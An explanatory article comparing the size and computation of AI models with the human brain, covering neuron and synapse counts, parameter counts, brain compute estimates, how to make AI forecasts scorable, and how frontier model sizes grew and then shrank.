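# When will AI exceed the human brain in complexity, and how far should confident AI timelines be trusted?

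## What does it mean for AI to exceed the complexity of the human brain?

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the size of AI models and the human brain by counting connections. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and roughly 100 trillion junctions between them. The largest AI models have trillions of adjustable numbers, most of which act as the strengths of connections in a network. Models have grown fast, so many people expect AI to exceed the brain in complexity before long, and to reach human-level intelligence when it does.

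Predicting that AI will exceed the human brain in complexity is different from predicting that it will exceed it in intelligence, and evidence that models are growing is not by itself evidence about intelligence. "Complexity" is also a loose word. Depending on what someone counts, AI passed the brain years ago, may pass it in the coming years, or is not on course to pass it at all.

### Neurons and synapses

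A neuron is a nerve cell that receives and sends signals. According to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, chemicals reach the neuron's fine branches, called dendrites, and change the electric charge inside the cell. If the charge passes a threshold, a pulse runs down a long extension of the cell, called the axon, and releases chemicals towards the next neuron. The junction where one neuron signals to another is called a synapse.

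Synapses change with experience. Frequent signals can strengthen a synapse for a few minutes or much longer, and a drop in signalling can weaken it. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones. These changes underlie learning and memory, so people who want a single number for the size of a brain usually count synapses rather than cells.

Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the usual figures for the human brain: more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand synapses per neuron on average. The synapse count is a round estimate, and other published figures are several times higher. For comparison, researchers who mapped a fruit fly's whole brain found 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

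### A network with 35 parameters

A parameter is a number inside an AI model that training adjusts, usually the strength of a connection between two units. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), an explainer for young readers, gives an example small enough to count by hand. Its network uses the length and width of a flower's sepals and petals to identify which of three kinds of iris it is. The network has four input units (one per measurement), four units in a middle layer and three output units (one per kind of iris). Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 28 connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength, and each of the seven units after the input layer has a bias, which shifts its result up or down. The total is 28 + 7 = 35 parameters.

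To classify a flower, each middle unit multiplies the four measurements by its four connection weights, adds the products and its bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The output units do the same with the four results from the middle layer, and the unit with the highest output gives the answer.

Before training, the weights are random and about one in three answers is right. During training, a computer runs 100 flowers of known kind through the network, measures the error, and changes all 35 numbers a little to reduce it. Then it repeats these steps. Training this network took about five seconds, after which it classified 48 of 50 new flowers correctly.

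The network has 35 parameters but only 11 units, and popular comparisons sometimes confuse the two. Comparing a model's parameters with the brain's 86 billion neurons means comparing connections with cells. This makes the model look about a thousand times bigger relative to the brain than comparing parameters with synapses would.

Parameter counts climb quickly as networks grow. The network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, which reads handwritten digits from small images, has only two middle layers of 16 units each but 13,002 weights and biases. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (Heaven, 2026, *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what's a parameter?*). Google does not publish the size of its more recent Gemini 3, but Heaven reports guesses ranging from one trillion to seven trillion parameters.

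Not all models use all their parameters on every input. Suppose someone trains four copies of the iris network, each on flowers from a different region, and adds a small selector that sends each flower to one copy. The total count is now 140, plus the selector's own parameters, but only 35 of the 140 are used on any given flower. A mixture-of-experts model does the same on a huge scale. It uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so its total count is larger than its active count. Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021 was such a model. It had 1.6 trillion parameters in total, nine times as many as GPT-3, but did much less arithmetic per word.

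A FLOP, the unit for that arithmetic, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on the database of the research group Epoch AI, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. So the iris network needs 56 FLOP per flower, two for each of its 28 weights, not counting the fixed function. A large language model also uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter to process a piece of text. Researchers measure training in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

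### The popular argument

Campaigners, journalists and bloggers have all made some version of the following argument:

1. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses.
2. AI models have trillions of parameters.
3. Models grow exponentially, which means that their size multiplies by a similar factor each year.
4. So models will soon pass the brain, and will then match or exceed human intelligence.

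*AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, uses figures from early 2024 to put models of GPT-4's size at about 1% of the brain. TIME (2023) wrote in October 2023 that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years. The projection is appealing because fewer than seven doublings separate one trillion from 100 trillion, and computing has a long history of doublings.

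The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that one parameter does about as much as one synapse. *Moore’s Law, but on Spice* (daveshap, 2021), a blog post that makes the same kind of extrapolation, flags this as a big "if". A weight in the iris network is a single number that stays fixed after training, while a synapse is a living structure that changes over milliseconds and over years. Matching one synapse might take one parameter or many, or a parameter might do more than a synapse.

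Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, leans towards that last possibility. In an interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT, and said that GPT-4 has hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. His tentative explanation was that the model may have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. If so, AI does not need 100 trillion connections to overtake people, at least in breadth of knowledge.

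The fruit fly also shows the gap between size and ability. GPT-3 has 3,500 times as many parameters as a fly has connections, but nobody concluded in 2020 that GPT-3 could steer a body through a room and land it upside down on the ceiling. Size still matters. Tom's Hardware's *A primer on key AI LLM concepts* fairly describes the ordinary experience with language models, which is that bigger is usually better but a model with more weights is not automatically smarter. This link between size and ability is much weaker than the popular argument requires.

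### Five meanings of "complexity"

In the popular argument, complexity means the number of connections. By that measure, the brain is still ahead if the estimate of 100 trillion connections for the brain and the guesses for current models are about right.

Complexity could instead mean stored information, which depends on how many bits (binary digits) each connection holds. Developers store parameters at different widths, such as 16, 8 or 4 bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, though it has the same number of connections either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a synapse holds 4 bits. A model with 16-bit parameters would then match the brain's storage at 25 trillion parameters, rather than 100 trillion. If models doubled in size every year (also an illustrative figure), they would match the brain's storage two years before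 they matched its number of connections. Storage size is only an upper limit on how much a model has learned, so even this count favors the model.

Computation per second depends on the hardware as well as the model. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, so its chips may do more arithmetic per second than a brain even if no single model has anywhere near 100 trillion parameters. Any date for when AI exceeds the brain by this measure depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain does, and those estimates differ enormously.

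Neuroscientists who call the brain complex often mean that it has many different kinds of parts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces artificial networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a device that is either on or off. Real brains have many kinds of cells, including support cells that help with communication at the synapse. AI models grow mostly by adding more copies of the same few kinds of unit. A model's parameter count can grow a hundredfold with no gain in variety, so there is no trend from which to predict when AI will exceed the brain's complexity in this sense.

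Finally, complexity can mean the range of abilities, which is probably what most readers care about and is the hardest to pin down. If Hinton is right, AI surpassed people in breadth of factual knowledge by 2023. In *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?*, Liu argues that people were still better at learning new information. A person can learn a friend's new phone number on hearing it, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after training. The dates at which AI exceeds people therefore differ by years from one ability to another.

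The neuroscientist Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, made fun of a news alert about a planned AI system that would exceed the powers of the brain. Burnett noted that in physics, power means energy per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts and a typical AI system uses far more, so in this sense AI is already more powerful than the brain. Burnett was joking, but this is a legitimate reading of "power", and it makes the forecast true before the planned system is built.

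### Three crossings

It helps to distinguish three dates. The size crossing is the date when a trained AI model first has as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. The compute crossing is the date when AI hardware or training first matches a stated estimate of the brain's computation. The ability crossing is the date when AI first does a stated range of tasks as well as people.

Those definitions require a stated estimate or a stated list of tasks, because without one we can't say when the crossing happens. For the compute crossing, we must also choose whether to compare speeds, in FLOP per second, or totals, in FLOP. Hardware has a speed, while a training run has a total. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain's total over that time is about a billion times its speed. Anyone who compares a training run's total with a brain's speed will be wrong by about that factor.

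AI could pass the brain in size, computing power and ability in any order, with gaps of any length between them. Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher who doubted that brain simulations could predict human-like AI, criticized one well-known forecast. According to Dettmers, the forecaster expected brain-like computing power in 2020 and strong AI, meaning human-like intelligence or better, in 2030, which left ten years between the two. People who make the popular argument assume no gap between passing the brain in size and matching it in ability, and they give no reason for this.

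### What makes a forecast scorable

Predictions about AI often give several time horizons. At a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that most experts expect AI to vastly outsmart people in five to 20 years, and added that it could take just a few, according to the magazine Worth. Others extend the range to a century. "Within 5, 20 or 100 years" combines three forecasts, each with a different chance of being right. Someone might give human-level AI a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The probability can't fall as the horizon lengthens, since anything that happens within five years also happens within 20. A person who offers all three horizons without probabilities can't be proved wrong until the 100 years are over.

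A forecast needs a measure, a threshold on that measure, a deadline and a probability before anyone can score it. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, question writers specify beforehand which outcomes count, and forecasters then give precise probabilities.

Most public claims about AI lack a measure, a threshold, a deadline or a probability. TIME's sentence about 100 trillion connections has a measure (connections), a threshold and a deadline (October 2028), but no probability, since the word "could" fits a 5% chance as well as a 95% one. In June 2026 Hinton predicted that AI would outstrip the world's best mathematicians within a decade, as Fortune (2026) reported. His prediction has a clear deadline but no measure, so it is unclear whether AI would have to be better only at proving theorems or also at choosing which problems are worth working on. The business blog Commoncog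 retells an example of a prediction with no deadline from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In November 2010 a group of economists and commentators warned the head of the US Federal Reserve that its policy risked inflation and a debased currency. Neither followed in the next few years, but the group could always answer that they were still on their way.

Take the vague claim "AI will soon exceed the human brain in complexity". One scorable version is:

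> There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2031, Epoch AI's public database will list a publicly available trained model with at least 100 trillion total parameters and a confidence rating of "Confident". If the database closes before that date, the forecast is void.

The 40% only illustrates the format, but the other details matter. "Trained" and "available to the public" rule out a file of 100 trillion random numbers. "Total" specifies how to count parameters in mixture-of-experts models. The confidence rating matters because Epoch AI often has to estimate. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three, whereas for a "Speculative" entry the factor is 31, so a listed 100 trillion could be anything from about 3 trillion to 3,100 trillion. The last sentence covers the risk that a data source may stop publishing, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities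 warns question writers about. Rethink Priorities also notes that such problems get worse over long horizons, because the world has more time to change until the question no longer makes sense. A 100-year forecast is almost certain to run into them.

Under the rewrite, a model could pass 100 trillion parameters and never get a "Confident" entry, because companies keep their parameter counts secret. The forecaster is now predicting disclosure as well as growth and should lower the probability accordingly.

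A forecast with all four parts is simple to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the model appears in time and 0.16 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, so a confident forecast scores very well when it is right and very badly when it is wrong. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and it takes many questions to distinguish someone whose 70% forecasts are sound from someone who should have said 60%.

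The rewritten forecast also covers only AI exceeding the brain in size. Anyone who believes that human-level intelligence will follow needs a second forecast that specifies a list of tasks, a group of people to compare against, a deadline, and a probability.

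## How large is the human brain, and is a synapse comparable to a model parameter?

The popular argument relies on two rough guesses: that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. Imaging one the way researchers imaged a fruit fly's would take an estimated 17 million years (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*). Researchers instead count synapses in tiny samples and multiply, and published totals range from about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) to 10¹⁵ (1,000 trillion). Neuron counts are more certain, though they come from very few brains.

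### Counting neurons in a dissolved brain

Neuron density varies widely across the brain, so counting the cells in a few thin slices and scaling up gives unreliable totals. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a method that avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid before counting.

Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, applied the method to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in 43 people. They ground each piece of tissue in a detergent solution until the cells' outer membranes dissolved and released the nuclei. After staining the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, they stirred the liquid to stop them settling and counted the nuclei in drops of a hundredth of a millilitre, at least four times. They then multiplied the average density of nuclei by the volume of liquid to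 get the number of cells, assuming one nucleus per cell.

Many of those cells are not neurons. To identify the neurons, the researchers added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and measured what share of at least 500 nuclei per sample lit up. For example, if a piece of cortex makes 200 millilitres of liquid with a million nuclei per millilitre, and 200 of 500 nuclei light up, the piece held 200 million cells, of which 80 million were neurons.

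NeuN does not mark every type of neuron. For example, it misses the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, though these are rare. The resulting error is small compared with the error from studying so few brains.

### The nine brains behind the neuron count

Until 2009, the usual estimate for the human brain was 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel looked for the research behind that figure and found none, according to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). In 2009 her group dissolved the brains of four men, aged 50 to 71, and reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) explains that this method also challenged the belief that the brain has a trillion glial (support) cells, ten for every neuron.

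Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, accepts the method and objects to the precision. The 2009 paper did not give a count for each brain, so Goriely, a mathematician, worked the four values back from the published average, spread and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With a sample this small, the true average for all men could be some way from 86. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval is

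mean ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n),

where n is the number of brains and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182, so the margin is 3.182 × 8.1 ÷ 2, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion.

In 2013, Lent's group published the only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find. The five brains came from women aged 71 to 84 and held between 62 and 72 billion neurons each. Each had fewer neurons than any of the men's brains. The same formula gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion for the women's average. Goriely's overall range of 61 to 99 billion runs from the bottom of this interval to the top of the men's. The range is for averages, so any one person's brain could fall outside it.

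Nobody has explained the gap between the men's and women's neuron counts. Scaling the women's average up in proportion to the men's heavier brains would raise it from 67 to 79 billion, but weight looks like a poor guide to neuron count, because among the five women the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Age doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because researchers now think the cortex loses very few neurons in healthy ageing. Goriely also raises the possibility that systematic errors differ between laboratories.

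Lent (2025) defended the figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Lent stressed how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death, argued for markers found in all neurons and no other cells, and recommended caution in using neuron numbers. According to Darwinian Conservatism, Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, replied that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but that rough estimates are still worth having.

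The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Goriely is right that four men's brains are not enough to establish a figure of 86.1 billion neurons for all humans, and the simple average of all nine brains is about 76 billion. But "around 86 billion" is accurate enough for a comparison with AI, since even the bottom of Goriely's range is only 30% lower.

The number of neurons in the cortex is less settled, and it matters more here because most synapses are in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. The lowest average matches the one Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found in the 43 brains they studied.

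### From neurons to synapses

The best estimates of total synapses start with direct counts in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) measured the volume of four neocortical regions, counted synapses in small blocks from each, and multiplied density by volume. It found an average of 164 trillion synapses in five young men, with a standard deviation of 17%. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* quotes a similar figure of 150 trillion from a separate 2003 paper. So the neocortex alone probably has more synapses than the 100 trillion that popular accounts give for the whole brain.

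AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives two ways to guess the whole brain's synapse count from the neocortex's. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses were spread evenly, the total would be 1.3 times the neocortical count. It uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses were distributed in proportion to energy use, the total would be 2.3 times the neocortical count. With 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the whole brain would have 180 to 320 trillion.

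The lower end looks more likely. *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) estimated minimum densities of excitatory synapses (those that make the next neuron more likely to fire) across more than a hundred regions of the mouse brain. Densities were highest in the cortex and a few related areas, and low in the brainstem and cerebellum. If the human brain is similar, the rest of the brain adds fewer synapses than its volume suggests.

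The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but perhaps only 5% of its synapses. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with only a handful of incoming synapses each. Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 each, but there are only tens of millions of them. Thirty million Purkinje cells with 200,000 synapses each would have 6 trillion in total, and 69 billion granule cells with five each would add about a third of a trillion.

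The very high totals mostly come from applying a synapse count for neurons in the neocortex to the whole brain. In 2015 Wikipedia multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion. AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to an article about the neocortex that put its neuron count at 20 billion, which would give only 140 trillion synapses. A second BioNumbers entry gives 360 trillion for the cortex, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but includes a warning that the per-neuron figure does not appear in the cited source.

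Nowinski found figures of 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron in the literature. Nowinski multiplies these by 86 billion neurons and halves the results, because each synapse joins two neurons, to get totals of 43 trillion to 1,290 trillion. Halving is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but not if it comes from dividing all the synapses in a block of tissue by the neurons in it, which counts each synapse once. The 30,000 figure seems to have been calculated the second way, since it is based on 4.5 million synapses and 158 neurons. It is also a figure for the cortex, so applying it to the granule cells of the cerebellum inflates the total far more than halving reduces it.

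A total of 10¹⁵ synapses is therefore hard to justify for an adult, though it may be closer to correct for a three-year-old. The Wikipedia article that AI Impacts consulted gave figures of about 10¹⁵ for young children and 100 to 500 trillion for adults. On this evidence, 150 to 200 trillion is a reasonable central estimate for an adult.

### One cubic millimetre of cortex

In 2024 Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues at Harvard and Google published the most detailed map yet of a piece of human brain, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the piece, a sliver of the temporal lobe, from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 millionths of a millimetre thick, photographed them with an electron microscope and used machine learning to trace the cells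 from slice to slice.

The 1.05-cubic-millimetre sample contained 57,180 cells, of which 16,087 were neurons. The software detected 149.9 million synapses. Manual checks showed that it missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. Correcting for these errors and for misclassified synapses gave 152.8 million, so the errors nearly cancel.

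Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the sample as one-millionth of a whole brain. Multiplying the sample's 150 million synapses by a million gives 150 trillion for the whole brain, which agrees with the estimates above.

The agreement is partly luck. The same multiplication gives the brain 16 billion neurons, about a fifth of the real number. Scaling by cell count instead of volume gives 450 trillion synapses, because the brain has about 170 billion cells of all kinds, three million times as many as the sample. Scaling by neurons gives 800 trillion, because the sample has about 9,300 synapses per neuron and the brain has 86 billion neurons. All three estimates use the same count of the same tissue, but they differ by up to a factor of five because the sample is not representative of the whole brain; it contains no cerebellum, for example.

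The mapped sample may not even be typical of the cortex. Its density of neurons was about a third lower than earlier estimates for the same part of the brain, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment. Its density of synapses is also low, at 143 million per cubic millimetre. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* reports 330 to 470 million in samples from other people. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) assumes 660 million throughout the cortex in its computer simulation. Part of the gap arises because the mapped sample includes some white matter, which has few synapses. Still, if the cortex has about 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter, these densities imply anywhere from 70 trillion to 330 trillion synapses.

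### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

Comparing the brain with a model requires both a synapse count and an assumption about how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. One way to estimate that number is to compare how much information a synapse and a parameter can each hold.

*Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) examined pairs of synapses that a single axon had formed on the same dendrite in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so they would be identical in size if the brain set synapse sizes perfectly. Their sizes differed by only about 8% on average, according to PsyPost's *memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*. The largest synapses in the sample were about 60 times the size of the smallest. With so little noise, that range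 has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 18% larger than the one before. Since a synapse's size correlates with its strength, each synapse can store an estimated log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

Researchers can measure how much information a model stores per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and tested how many of the facts they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them. The amount they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

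Dividing 4.7 by 3.6 gives 1.3 parameters per synapse, and dividing 4.7 by 2 gives 2.4. By this measure, 150 trillion synapses would match roughly 200 to 350 trillion parameters.

This comparison favours the brain, however, because it sets what a synapse could hold against what researchers have recovered from trained models. A synapse could hold 4.7 bits if the brain used every distinguishable size to record something useful, whereas the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter were actually recovered. Measured by capacity, a parameter stored at 16 bits could hold 16 bits, which would make it worth about three synapses. Nobody has measured how many bits of recoverable knowledge a synapse holds, so a fair comparison with the 2 to 3.6 bits isn't possible.

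### Imitating a single neuron

A stronger reason to think that a simple count understates the brain's complexity is that a cortical neuron, unlike a unit in an AI model, does more than add up its inputs. Signals that arrive close together on one branch of its dendrites can set off a local response before anything reaches the cell body.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this adds. They fed random input signals to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict its firing to the millisecond from the same inputs. A good match took five to eight layers. NMDA receptors produce much of the local response in the dendrites, and when they were removed from the simulated cell, a network with a single middle layer was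 enough.

A network with seven layers of 128 units, a size in that range, has at least 6 × 128 × 128, or about 98,000, weights between its layers. The mapped cortex has 9,300 synapses per neuron, so this is around ten parameters per synapse.

Ten is too high as a general rate because most of those 98,000 weights describe how a cell of this type behaves, and the brain has billions of cells that follow the same biology. A program that imitated a million such neurons could store the common part once and keep only the synapse strengths separately for each cell. Exact imitation is also a demanding test. A brain would need many neurons to reproduce the arithmetic of one AI unit to several decimal places, but that wouldn't show that the unit is as complex as all those neurons. The experiment does show that a neuron can do more than an AI unit, but it is still unknown how much of that capacity the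 brain needs for thinking.

### How much computation does the brain do?

Estimates of the brain's computation are similarly uncertain. The most thorough is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put most weight on 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

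The range comes mainly from adding up the brain's parts. Carlsmith took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumed that the average neuron fires once every 1 to 10 seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effects of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and the FLOP per signal by a factor of 100, which together account for the whole factor of 10,000.

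Carlsmith checked this against other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation that job needs. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, so if each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more FLOP per second than that. A fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally, though Carlsmith drew no firm estimate from it. Carlsmith judged overall that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* quotes a similar published range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

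These estimates depend heavily on how much of each neuron's detail a computer must reproduce. Modeling a neuron as a seven-layer network, updated every millisecond, would take about 200 million FLOP per second. Doing this for all 16 billion cortical neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, thirty times the top of Carlsmith's range. The higher figure is appropriate only if a computer must imitate each neuron closely, rather than just do the same tasks as the brain. Forecasters have used estimates like Carlsmith's to predict when human-level AI will arrive, which requires further assumptions.

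Synapses and model parameters can be compared by how much computation each does. Carlsmith's figures work out to 0.1 to 100 FLOP per second for each synapse. An active parameter in a language model does two FLOP for each token (piece of text), so at 50 tokens a second it does 100 FLOP per second, which is the top of the range for a synapse.

### Redundant and barely trained synapses

If a parameter does at least as much as a synapse, one parameter may be worth several synapses. Anatomy gives this some support, because an AI model normally has one weight for each pair of connected units, while a neuron can form many synapses on the same partner. Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked one neuron's axon by hand and found that it contacted 397 other cells. It made one synapse on 72% of them, two to four on most of the rest, and 53 on one cell, an average of about 1.6 per connected pair. If all neurons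 were like this one, 150 trillion synapses would amount to fewer than 100 trillion connected pairs. The uncorrected data for the whole sample show fewer repeats, with just one synapse in 96.5% of connections, but the software missed some repeats because it often broke axons into pieces.

Measuring the brain by how much people learn reduces the estimate of its size even more. Filling 100 trillion synapses with 4.7 bits each by the age of 30 would mean storing about 500,000 bits every second. The senses could supply that much, since Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. But people seem to keep very little of it. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits, or one for every 100,000 synapses. The tests covered material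 such as words and pictures but left out skills such as walking or recognizing a voice, which may take up far more. Even if Landauer's estimate was 1,000 times too low, most of the storage in the brain's synapses would be unused or hold copies.

AI models get far more out of each connection than brains do because they train much more heavily. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models from April 2024 has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to process it and four to calculate the corrections, so each parameter went through about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP. That is at least 900 times as much as a synapse performs in 30 years, which is between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ FLOP on Carlsmith's figures. This is consistent with Hinton's remark that GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person, with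 about 1% of the connections.

This does not show that a parameter is worth 900 synapses. The brain may have so many synapses because it has so little experience to learn from. A learner with many connections and few examples can try many possible explanations at once, and people do learn a new word or game from far fewer examples than models need. The extra synapses could be useful for that kind of learning. Models also have redundant weights. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, deleted at least half of the weights in models as large as GPT-3 with little loss of accuracy.

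### The brain equivalent in parameters

The brain equivalent is the number of parameters that would do the work of a whole brain. Multiplying a synapse count by an exchange rate, the number of parameters each synapse is worth, gives this number. Neither the low nor the high case in the table below uses a measured rate. The low case uses the popular synapse count and assumes that ten synapses are worth one parameter because of redundancy and light training. The high case uses the largest published round number for synapses and assumes ten parameters per synapse, based on the imitation of a single neuron.

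The middle case uses one parameter per synapse, mainly because the arguments on each side are about equally strong and none gives a very reliable number. The size crossing also assumes this rate. At that rate, the target is closer to 200 trillion parameters than the usual 100 trillion. The low and high cases differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, which is enough to move any predicted date by years. The highest guess for Gemini 3, seven trillion parameters, is already close to the low case.

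| Case | Synapses in the brain | Parameters per synapse | Brain equivalent in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 trillion | 0.1 | 10 trillion (10¹³) |
| Middle | 200 trillion | 1 | 200 trillion (2 × 10¹⁴) |
| High | 1,000 trillion | 10 | 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) |

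## How large are current AI models, and how have they grown?

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the largest leading model whose developer has published its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4% of the 200 trillion that would match the brain at one parameter per synapse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have ranged from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion parameters.

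Parameter counts grew about 39-fold a year at first and then about twofold a year. After GPT-4, they fell for almost two years.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, uses the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, referred to a "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in a 2024 keynote, and many people took this as confirmation.

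To get an annual growth factor, divide the later size by the earlier one and take the root for the number of years between them:

growth per year = (later size ÷ earlier size)^(1 ÷ years)

From GPT-1 to GPT-3, this gives an annual growth factor of 1,496^(1/2), or about 39. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, released 2.75 years apart, it gives 10.3^(1/2.75), or about 2.3. At that slower pace, leading models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI, estimated instead that leading models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4, with about 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and about 400 billion in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

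The strongest evidence for this came from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The best of them at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

### Why leading models shrank

The biggest change was that hundreds of millions of people started using AI. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token and use takes two, so serving a model takes more total computation than training it once customers have used three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. Halving a model's size halves the computation needed for each token it serves, so a developer who expects heavy use is better off training a smaller model on more text. Meta released 70-billion-parameter versions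 of both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text.

Researchers had also changed their minds about the best model size for a given amount of training computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computation. According to these formulas, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times as large. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the model should be only about three times as large, with the rest of the computation used to train it on more data. This works out to roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. The team trained a model called Chinchilla to test its formula.

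GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter. Training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train a model of only about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Changing this ratio alone could therefore make a model more than three times smaller without reducing the computation spent on it.

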